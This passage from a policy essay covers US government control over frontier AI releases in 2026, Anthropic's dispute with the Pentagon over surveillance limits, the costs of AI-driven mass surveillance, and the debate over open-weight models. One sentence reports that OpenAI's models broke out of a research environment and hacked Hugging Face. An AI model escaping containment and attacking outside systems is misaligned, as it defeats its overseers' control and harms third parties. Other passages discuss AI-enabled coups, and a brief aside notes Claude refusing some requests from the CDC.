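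On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable remained off limits, Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic was still discussing access for its other partners, including foreign ones, with the government. A foreign water company that had qualified for Glasswing in early June therefore had to wait for the outcome of those discussions.

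As Anthropic described it, the order did not stop the company's American employees from using both models during the nineteen days when its customers had no access to them. Partners presumably still had the older Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said its other models were unaffected.

People who had built their work on Fable had no copy to fall back on. The argument that downloadable weights protect against abuse of power rests on events like this, which were hypothetical before June 2026.

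### GPT-5.6 and the question of licensing

On the day Lutnick sent the second letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers. OpenAI said it had shown the government what the model could do, told officials which customers would take part, and then limited the release at the government's request. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* cites a report that officials would approve customers case by case. Two White House offices had raised concerns, and the administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to look for threats before hostile governments got the model. It was unclear what made a customer eligible.

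Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, in contrast to what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI objected to making the arrangement permanent because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from many of the defenders who needed them. OpenAI planned a general release within weeks.

The government's request to OpenAI was not quite voluntary, because OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two products. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the OpenAI case as proof that the government was not simply singling out Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the executive order as an involuntary approval system presented as voluntary, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary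 "in name only". In October 2026, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* also called the result licensing in practice.

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The executive order says developers may decline to take part.
2. The Commerce Department has claimed the power to cut off a model's foreign users without notice.
3. A developer that cannot sort its users by nationality then has to cut off everyone.
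4. So a developer with a strong new model has good reason to get the government's approval first, as it would under a licensing law.

The second step is the weakest, because a court might reject the department's claim. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a compulsory licence without authority from Congress. But the threat may work even if it is illegal, because a company that wins its lawsuit a year later has still lost a year of sales, and models are out of date within months.

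In some ways this is worse than ordinary licensing, where applicants can read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. Even the powerful licensing board that Howard feared would have had members and kept minutes. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the new arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. It said the order of 12 June did not meet that standard.

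### A framework nobody outside may read

The White House announced in early August that its framework for testing AI models was finished. It would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still secret.

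The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials still declined to hand over the main documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld them all in full. One is a seven-page text of the framework dated 31 July. The group had also asked for the documents that identify the trusted partners.

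There are decent reasons to keep part of this secret. Developers could use a published description of the hacking tests to train for them, and thieves could use a list of the organisations with the best hacking model to pick targets. Neither reason applies to the rules for choosing partners, or the legal authority for the framework, which the group had also requested.

The public may also have less information about the models themselves. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays a report that the administration told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing what leading models can do. If the report is right, officials still get the early warning that NTIA wanted, but the public does not.

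### Who decided who could prepare

The best argument for selected access is that it gave defenders time. The partners found thousands of serious flaws before equally capable models were common, and several organisations had the model instead of one. Some head start was clearly better than none, though how much a head start of a given length is worth is partly a mathematical question.

It also limited preparation to the organisations on the list. Those left off had no way to appeal and could only hope that their suppliers were on it. The party that drew up the list changed within ten weeks, as the table shows.

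| Date in 2026 | Who decided | Who could use the newest model |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic | Its own staff |
| 7 April | Anthropic | About 50 partners as well |
| 2 June | Anthropic, after talks with the US government and others | About 150 more partners, once they met the security requirements |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Partners (Mythos 5) and the public (Fable 5) |
| 12 June | Commerce Department | No customers |
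| 26 June | Commerce Department | Approved American organisations (Mythos 5) |
| 1 July | Commerce Department and Anthropic | The public again (Fable 5), and approved American organisations (Mythos 5) |

Anthropic's choices in April were defensible and mostly widened access. The Commerce Department's order narrowed it, for a reason that seems weak, judging by Anthropic's tests. But Anthropic had made that order easier to carry out. It held the only copies of the model, had already accepted that some people should not have it, and had introduced the idea of a trusted partner, so the government only had to take over the list of partners.

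Premise 2 of the self-defeat objection should therefore be a little broader. A developer that withholds a model still has the model, but in a country with a strong executive it may lose the power to decide who else gets it. A company that withholds a model because it trusts its own judgement has to consider how long it will be able to act on that judgement.

### Coups after Mythos

A forum post written soon after the announcement argues that Mythos makes some coups more plausible. A small group could, at a critical moment, disrupt the computer systems a country depends on, so a plot would need fewer people. The post also suggests that Mythos makes Forethought's scenario, in which a plotter hacks an army's robots, feel like a near-term threat.

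The claim about numbers has some support. Anthropic engineers without security training got working exploits overnight, and a plot that once needed a team of expert hackers might now need one person with access. But being able to disrupt a country doesn't make someone able to govern it. According to Davidson, a coup succeeds when soldiers and officials believe it already has, and a power cut would not obviously convince them. It might even unite them against whoever caused it.

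The claim about robots is weaker. It depends on an army having replaced many of its soldiers with machines, which none had done in 2026. Military systems should also be among the best defended, and in the British tests Mythos was unreliable against hardened networks. Later models are better, so this casts more doubt on the date than on the scenario.

The post correctly predicted that other developers would soon catch up and that open-weight models would follow. Its best point was that states would treat access to the strongest models as a question of sovereignty, and that plotters would try to pressure or infiltrate whoever controlled it. In June the US government cut off foreigners' access by nationality. It was using a claimed legal power, not plotting a coup, but it succeeded within hours. The post's view of Anthropic as the gatekeeper to worry about was already out of date two months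 after the announcement.

### What governments did with the model

Anthropic gave Mythos to organisations from several governments for testing before the April announcement. They examined hacking, weapons, manipulation and the risk of losing control of the model. The British institute published its results. The institute and American officials also spent weeks trying to break Fable's safeguards before its launch.

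By the end of June, Anthropic had worked for ten weeks with two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and "relevant national security agencies", which it did not name. When it announced Fable's return, it promised the government earlier access to future models, a large amount of computing power for testing and research, and staff to work on shared priorities. These promises make the US government a full state partner, with access to the model and influence over who else gets it.

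All of this describes testing and research. It doesn't show whether any agency also used Mythos for its own operations, such as breaking into foreign networks or searching for people, or had a version with fewer safeguards than the partners' version. The NSA, which has a central role under the executive order, is part of the Defense Department, so the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic is weak evidence that the armed forces did not use Mythos.

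The order subjects the government's 30 days of access to a model to "use" requirements as well as confidentiality rules, but it does not specify what uses are allowed. If the framework does, the details are in the seven pages that the government has withheld, so the public cannot tell whether an agency that receives a model before everyone else may only test it or may also use it to spy.

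## Mass surveillance: closed models, open models and the state

To watch a whole population, a state needs data about people and a way to go through it. Withholding a model's weights doesn't affect the data, and it limits how much of it the state can go through only if the state can't get a good enough model elsewhere. Seger and colleagues listed surveillance among the misuses of AI but left it out of their examples of models to withhold, and events since then mostly support that choice.

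### What a language model adds

States have long collected more information than they could read. The US Treasury's financial-crime unit receives roughly 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them, according to an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. Immigration agents search the database of these reports about a million times a year, but they have to know what to search for. A language model could read every report and suggest suspects.

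A model can also link records that reveal little separately. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that American law allows the government to buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can assemble these records into a picture of almost anyone's life. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) warns that governments could use language models to identify the dissidents and journalists behind pseudonymous accounts. The researchers could check their matches only for users who had revealed their identities, and those users may share more about themselves than a careful dissident would.

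Surveillance used to need many loyal people. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) notes that about 1% of East Germany's population served as informants, on top of the secret police's full-time staff. Informants can get bored, lie or take pity on a neighbour. An AI system that works for whoever controls its training or instructions could replace many of them. Forethought had a similar fear that robots could replace soldiers who might refuse to take part in a coup.

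A rough calculation shows how far the cost has fallen. Suppose a state holds a million tokens of text a year about each person. That is about 750,000 words, or 2,000 words a day of messages, searches, purchases and movements. A clerk who reads 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one person's text for the year. The table is based on a clerk's cost of $30 an hour and a population of 340 million, about that of the United States.

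| Reader | Price | Cost per person per year | Cost for the whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $30 an hour | $1,500 | $510 billion |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 per million tokens | $8 | $2.7 billion |
| Small open-weight model | About 10 cents per million tokens | 10 cents | $34 million |

Without AI, the state would need 8.5 million full-time clerks. With AI, it could have a small model read every file and pass the most suspicious 1% to a stronger one, for a total of about $61 million. These figures leave out the cost of getting the data, writing the summaries and sending someone to visit the people flagged.

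Mistakes may be a bigger obstacle than money. If the small model flagged one innocent person in a hundred, it would flag about 3.4 million people. That would overwhelm a police force that has to convince a judge in each case, but a government that mainly wants to frighten people might accept the errors.

Much of the work of mass surveillance is reading and summarising, which small models with public weights already do fairly well. A government that has to wait six months for the newest model therefore loses much less in surveillance than it would in hacking or weapons research.

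### Anthropic's two limits

The best-documented attempt by a developer to keep a state from using its model for surveillance is Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department's terms of use allowed it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with Claude, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

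In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

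Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He thought AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons but might one day be vital for defence. He wrote that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. As models improve, the limit on weapons could therefore lapse, but surveillance only becomes more dangerous.

Pentagon officials replied that the military does not conduct domestic surveillance and that the rules already forbade both uses, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities*. If so, Anthropic's limits should have changed little for them. But the dispute was about what a government may lawfully do, and the law allows a good deal. In a letter to Hegseth in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote that the department regularly acquires huge commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. Under an "all lawful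 uses" clause, the department could presumably use AI to analyze them.

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

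But the government did not act as if it feared the company. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic two days earlier, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said "I think we are very close here". In April, according to news reports that the court cites, the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos. The reports don't establish what the agency used it for, but they suggest that a surveillance agency had access to Anthropic's strongest model despite the dispute.

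### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. They reached opposite conclusions.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| What counts as a supply-chain risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
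| Anthropic's control over Claude | It cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has it | It shapes every new version through training |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic wins | The Pentagon wins, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin also blocked Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's order to contractors, as Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The decision in Washington leaves the other designation in force, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's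 Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was likely to appeal against Lin's ruling.

Neither decision gives a developer much power over how a government uses its model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes. The digital-rights group EFF notes in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that she also left open whether a company's choices about the use of its technology count as protected speech. The appeals court agreed that the constitution protects Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety, but did not agree that the Pentagon had excluded the company because of that advocacy.

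The appeals court's reading of the law could also discourage other developers from refusing the government's demands. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes dissenting judge Karen Henderson's warning that whoever replaces Anthropic must agree to Hegseth's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Anthropic says its designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A smaller company might not survive that, and its managers would know this before negotiating.

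### How much of a check Anthropic was

Even while the contract was in force, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that, after supplying the model, the company cannot see the Pentagon's requests, change the model or shut it down. The version for national security customers records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic cannot see the scores.

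The Pentagon therefore had a model that its developer could not switch off, which is the main thing people want from downloadable weights. Anthropic's ordinary customers had no such protection, as they found in June when Fable was unavailable for nineteen days. In this case, withholding the weights gave the state more secure access than it gave the public.

Anthropic could still influence Claude's behaviour through training, and trained refusals can obstruct an agency's work. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had to help resolve the problem. But surveillance is harder to train against than questions about dangerous germs, because summarising a person's file looks like ordinary office work. A model processing one file also can't easily detect that other copies are processing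 340 million more.

Anthropic could also decline to supply the next version. The appeals court thought this mattered because the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This gives Anthropic leverage as long as no other company sells anything as good. By 1 May the Pentagon had signed agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks. Warren complained that the Pentagon had released almost nothing about the terms, and asked whether any of the eight had obtained limits on surveillance.

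OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement in principle hours after Hegseth's order and said he had received guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that observers doubted this, because Hegseth had just refused to give Anthropic the same guarantees. Windows on Theory argues that the deal should be judged by the safeguards built into the model and the monitoring of its use, not by the wording of the contract. That seems right, and Anthropic's experience supports it, but outsiders can't check safeguards on a classified network any more easily than they can read the contract.

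The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's limits deserves consideration. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had once suggested that the department phone them in real time for permission to cross one of the limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Before the ban, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use. Still, a general might reasonably not want to depend on the company's answer. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Joel Thayer (2026) argues that the armed forces can't be sure they can rely on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses.

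This argument is much stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Soldiers could die if a model stopped working in battle, but hardly anyone would die if it couldn't be used to sort through Americans' location data. Even so, people who worry about concentrated power can't be entirely happy with a company that can overrule an elected government, as Anthropic could have done if its limits had worked perfectly.

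The limits also protected only Americans. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work, so they did not protect a journalist in Brazil or a dissident in Egypt. Anthropic could have dropped the limits at any time, as it dropped most of its other restrictions during the negotiations. EFF welcomed Lin's ruling but argued that people's privacy should not depend on closed-door bargaining between the military and an AI company. It wants Congress to pass privacy laws.

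### Governments that use open weights

A government can use an open-weight model without negotiating with its developer. TechSpot reports that the Pentagon chose two of its eight suppliers, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI, partly for their open models, which the department can inspect and modify.

Nvidia's agreement centres on its Nemotron models, which can carry out long tasks on their own. If such a model refuses a request, the department's engineers can retrain it without asking anyone. None of this shows that the Pentagon uses open models to watch Americans. Reflection had not yet released a model to the public when Warren wrote to Hegseth.

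The evidence from China is suggestive but thin. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutes linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model to process military intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta could not take the weights back. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts whose users were working on a tool to monitor social media for posts about protests in Western countries. The users said the tool's reports went to Chinese authorities. OpenAI's investigators believed the tool ran on Llama, and they discovered the tool only because its makers had also used ChatGPT to fix its code.

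The army researchers built something, but their work doesn't show that soldiers used it, and the makers of the monitoring tool had a commercial reason to exaggerate their connections. Neither case shows how many police forces and security agencies use open models without disclosing it. Developers receive no usage reports from downloaded models, so most such use is probably missing from the public record.

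It is also hard to tell how much difference the open weights made. China has its own leading developers, and a government that could stop them from publishing a model could probably also obtain one they kept private. If DeepSeek withheld its next model, foreigners would lose access to it, but the Chinese security services probably would not.

### Why Chinese officials do not seem worried

China has allowed its companies to publish one strong open model after another. One might expect an authoritarian government to ban such models if they helped citizens much more than the state. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Graham Webster (2026) offers hypotheses about why China has not banned them, drawing on a year of conversations with Chinese and foreign experts.

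Chinese officials see advantages in publishing model weights. Doing so has spread Chinese technology around the world, helped start-ups attract money and talent, and put pressure on American companies' prices. Chinese developers are also short of chips, which makes it hard to serve customers and train the next model at the same time.

Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents with AI, for several reasons:

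- Anyone who goes online in China and uses the platforms that reach large numbers of people passes through several layers of identity checks and surveillance, so the authorities could probably trace an attempt to mobilise the public.
- Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights when they come out.
- The most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.
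- Discontent widespread enough to overwhelm the police would threaten the government with or without AI.

He thinks cyberattacks are more likely to change officials' minds, though they had not done so by August. He also warns against reading too much into President Xi Jinping's July speech, which encouraged openness but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. He thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control.

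Webster's account is persuasive about revolts, because a model can write a thousand leaflets but somebody still has to distribute them on a network that the state watches. It is less persuasive about quieter uses. A lawyer searching a client's case files or a reporter translating leaked documents doesn't need to reach millions of people, and a smaller model may be good enough. Users can also train away some of a model's political restrictions. The government may tolerate all this because it considers such people a nuisance rather than a threat, but open models can still be useful to them.

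### A model on a dissident's own computer

Alex Gladstein (2026) makes the case for open-weight models in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*. He has spent two years working with the Human Rights Foundation to train activists to use AI. His example is a woman who has one night to plan a protest and needs AI to finish in time. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, a government can demand them, and a spy or rogue employee can steal them. If she runs a model on her own computer, her questions stay private.

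Gladstein adds that closed models usually require a credit card from a bank the company trusts, which excludes billions of people. He has worked with activists including Srdja Popovic from Serbia and Leopoldo López from Venezuela. The activists have used AI assistants to build online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down.

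These examples show that AI helps activists, but Gladstein also needs to show that they could not have done the work with closed models. He concedes that running a model locally is still at an early stage. The models that fit on a phone are too weak for the personal assistants he recommends. An activist who rents a bigger machine still has to trust its owner not to read her data or cut her off. A local model also won't help if the police have put spyware on her laptop.

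He also claims that nobody can stop people from downloading a model, which is too strong, because a state can block the website. But anyone who gets a copy can pass it on by memory stick, and the state can't withdraw it. Fable's sudden withdrawal in June makes this part of his argument more convincing than it would have been a year earlier.

### Who gains more

The state's critics may have the same model as the state without having its data or powers. A citizen who downloads a model capable of reading 340 million files doesn't have those files, and she can't buy everyone's location history, demand bank records or send the police to anyone's home.

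Journalists are a partial exception, because they sometimes have a leak or a large set of public records. An open model could help a small newsroom go through a million pages of police contracts without showing them to an American company. Their reporting could expose surveillance but would not stop it.

What publication changes depends on the state.

| Who | Without published weights | What publication adds |
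|---|---|---|
| The US government | Buys closed models and negotiates the terms | Freedom from a supplier's terms and refusals |
| The Chinese government | Can turn to the country's own developers | Probably little |
| A poorer government with few engineers | Depends on foreign suppliers, who might refuse | A cheap model that nobody can take away |
| Dissidents and journalists | Use services that can read their questions and cut them off | Privacy and a lasting copy, but no new data |

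Poorer governments probably gain the most surveillance capability from published weights. The hardware costs a few hundred thousand dollars, which a ministry can easily afford but most activists cannot. But these governments can already download models that are good enough to read messages, so withholding the next model protects their citizens only if it is much better at surveillance than those. Rich governments have more options, and could even train a model in secret, which Amodei has suggested may be the most dangerous kind.

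A government's critics benefit less from open weights than the government does, but their benefit is harder to replace. A government that can't download a model can usually buy one, while a dissident who needs privacy from both companies and states has no good substitute for a local copy. This is a reason to keep publishing models small enough to run on a laptop, but it applies much less to the largest models, which few dissidents could run.

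The self-defeat objection is therefore only half right about surveillance. Withholding weights leaves the capability with the state, but premise 3, that the harm comes from unequal possession of the model, is mostly false here. The harm comes from unequal possession of data and of the power to act on it, and publishing weights changes neither. A law requiring a warrant before the government could buy people's location records would restrict the Pentagon whether it used Claude, Nemotron or a model of its own.

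## The open-weights letter of July 2026: does release spread power?

A state's critics can download its surveillance model but not its data. Computing power poses a similar problem for other capabilities, because a model can't run without chips. In the summer of 2026, people who build and fund AI argued publicly about this.

The dispute began with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration considered acting against open models, including through sanctions on Chinese developers. American officials accused those developers of distillation (training one model on another's outputs). On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models had to meet the same standards as American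 ones, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that there were no detailed safety standards for American models yet.

### "Single points of failure"

The industry replied with an open letter dated 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories at first, all organisations, and 77 three days later, according to PPC Land. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counts 235 by early August and credits Microsoft with organising the effort.

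Most of the letter is about business. With open weights, a start-up or a university can build on an advanced model without training one, and a customer can't get locked into a single supplier. The letter also says that competition stops the gains from AI ending up "in a few hands". It admits that developers lose control of weights they publish and that modified copies are hard to trace. It still opposes a ban, because defenders need models as good as the attackers'.

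The letter's passage on power says that closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If advanced AI is confined to a few such models, it argues, the result is "a small number of single points of failure".

Recent events supported this. Fable's customers had lost access to it for nineteen days in June. Constantin (2026) remarks in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that Anthropic itself had at that time made much the same case as the letter. In July OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and was one of the letter's first signers. The programmer who writes as antirez concluded that the first serious AI accident will probably happen inside a leading laboratory while its staff are testing a new model.

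But in engineering, a single point of failure is a part whose breakdown stops the whole system, whereas a developer with exclusive access is most dangerous when its model works perfectly. The letter doesn't mention coups or what a developer might do with its own model, so it supports only Chatham House's mild form of the self-defeat objection, a worry about oligopoly and dependence.

The letter also doesn't commit any signer to publishing anything. It asks the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, which suggests its writers knew weights alone would not be enough to spread power.

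### What the signers sell

Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) that Nvidia also benefits if many companies train and run models, because none of them may then be strong enough to develop its own chips. Hugging Face needs models to host. The later list of signers, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), includes Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, which rent out computing power and can earn money from a model no matter who made it. Amazon is also Anthropic's largest investor, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026).

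OpenAI's signature is the hardest to accept as sincere. On 22 July Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as aligned in warning policymakers about powerful open models. By the end of that weekend OpenAI and Google had both signed the letter, which required nothing of them, and they continued to sell access to closed models.

Academics have an interest too. Artzi admits that his own research depends on open models. These interests don't make the letter wrong, but many of the signers own or sell chips and would gain from free models even if hardly anyone else became more powerful.

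### Amodei's answer

Anthropic did not sign the letter. On 27 July Dario Amodei replied in a post on the company's website that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

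Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers publishing the weights "irrelevant" to this danger, since a state that trains a model can use it either way.

His secondary fear is that people will use models for cyberattacks and biological attacks, and that models will have bad goals of their own. He thinks open weights may increase these risks because developers can't monitor or recall the models. Still, he sees no point in forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models, because a ban on legitimate businesses is unlikely to affect terrorists.

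He proposes three remedies:

- The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling. Amodei argues that China makes too few chips of its own to overtake the United States.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier with far fewer chips than training from scratch would take.
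- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass through safety tests before release. He thinks this would have to be global to work, and that China might agree because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

So despite his fear about power, he doesn't ask anyone to withhold weights. If distillation helps China catch up, a free download of the strongest American model would presumably help it more. He doesn't make that argument, perhaps because no American company was publishing a model that strong.

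Amodei's fear about misuse might still lead to withholding. If a closed model fails a safety test, its developer can add filters and monitoring. The developer of an open model has fewer options and may have to keep the weights if retraining doesn't help. Amodei says tests should settle whether open models are riskier, and mentions new training methods that might make them safer. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls his position ambiguous, because he praises open models that lack dangerous capabilities while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year.

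Amodei also rejects the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He expects the opposite in biology, because an attacker might turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence takes years even in the best case. According to Fortune (2026), this directly disagrees with a key point of the letter, and Amodei also undermined the letter more subtly by saying that chip exports, distillation and safety testing concerned him more.

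Anthropic has a lot of money at stake. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, relays a report that the company's revenue was running at an annual rate of $65 billion in August, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. A nearly equal model that anyone can run threatens that revenue. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this was never his goal. His own remedies, limits on chips and distillation, would also help Anthropic commercially by slowing the Chinese developers that undercut its prices. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes the company as the only one left defending a business model that Google and OpenAI also depend on.

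Stopping distillation would have a less obvious effect on power. When a developer sells access to a closed model, competitors can train their own models on its answers to help them catch up, which is one reason withheld capabilities don't stay exclusive for long. If Amodei's remedy worked, withholding weights would give the developer a longer lead over American rivals and universities as well as over China, unless the rules distinguished carefully between them.

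### The August dispute over chips

Amodei's July post dealt with the power of foreign governments but hardly touched on the power of companies like his own. In August he had to discuss that too. Gavin Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, another signer of the letter, said on a podcast that people he trusted had told him Amodei talked of Anthropic one day being the last private company left. An Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense".

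Baker then argued that if AI is dangerous, society can either concentrate it in the hands of a few companies and politicians or spread it as widely as possible, and that history gives little reason to trust the few. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, agreed. According to TechFeed's summary, he compared AI to the printing press and the internet, which made people more capable by widening access to knowledge, and argued that society needs diverse AI systems for the same reason it needs diverse media. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to spread widely, while Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize".

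In a post on X, Amodei called this "a false choice". He argued that AI inherently concentrates power because of the scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power. Whoever can afford the most chips gets the best model and can run the most copies of it. He wrote that open weights help "some" but shift the concentration toward those with the most computing power, roughly the leading AI companies "plus maybe hardware providers".

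Amodei instead proposes regulation that binds only the leaders. He cited a California law, SB 53, which exempts companies below $500 million in annual revenue, and said that Anthropic wanted stricter tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones. He also pointed to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of 28 July in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. He would prefer pacing that slows the best models and leaves those catching up alone. That would narrow the gap by slowing the leaders rather than by helping those behind, as publishing weights does.

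Sacks answered that a federal testing agency would create long queues and handicap the United States against China, and that companies like Anthropic would shape the rules for their own benefit. This is a serious objection to Amodei's remedy, and the government's treatment of Fable in June strengthens it. But it leaves Amodei's point about chips unanswered, as does LeCun's comparison, because a printed book, unlike a model, needs no power station and is as useful to one reader as to another.

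A year earlier, Sacks had been content with competition that included closed models. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes him as pleased that five major American companies were "vigorously competing on frontier models". Having five competing companies is much safer than having one, but hardly anyone would call that a wide distribution of power.

### What it costs to run Kimi K3

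Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. Sixteen of Nvidia's H200 chips have enough memory to hold them, with room left for users' conversations. GMI Cloud, which rents out chips, charges $2.60 an hour for each H200, so a set of sixteen costs $41.60 an hour. The table applies that price to three users. The state in the last row runs 10,000 sets, or 160,000 chips, and would probably buy them instead of renting.

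| User | Use | Cost per year | Computing power, compared with the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | One set, three hours a week | $6,500 | 1 |
| Firm | One set, day and night | $364,000 | 56 times |
| State | 10,000 sets, day and night | $3.6 billion | About 560,000 times |

All three have the same weights. The firm's bill is about what it might pay two or three engineers, and the state's is well under 1% of annual US defence spending.

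Most people would buy access from a hosting company that shares its chips among many customers, which costs far less than renting a whole set. With an open model they can choose among many hosts, so no single company can cut them off, although a government could still order every host in its territory to stop.

Some will soon be able to avoid hosts. In October Meta published an open model with 816 billion parameters that runs on high-end Apple desktop computers. It uses only 42 billion of them at a time, which makes it much faster than if it used them all.

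Many people can now run a single copy of a strong model, but Amodei's argument is about how many copies someone can run. As Forethought acknowledged, the number of copies matters less for strategy than for research. One copy can check a new law for a clause that would let a president stay in office, or advise an opposition party on how to fight it.

### How a release can end a monopoly and help almost nobody

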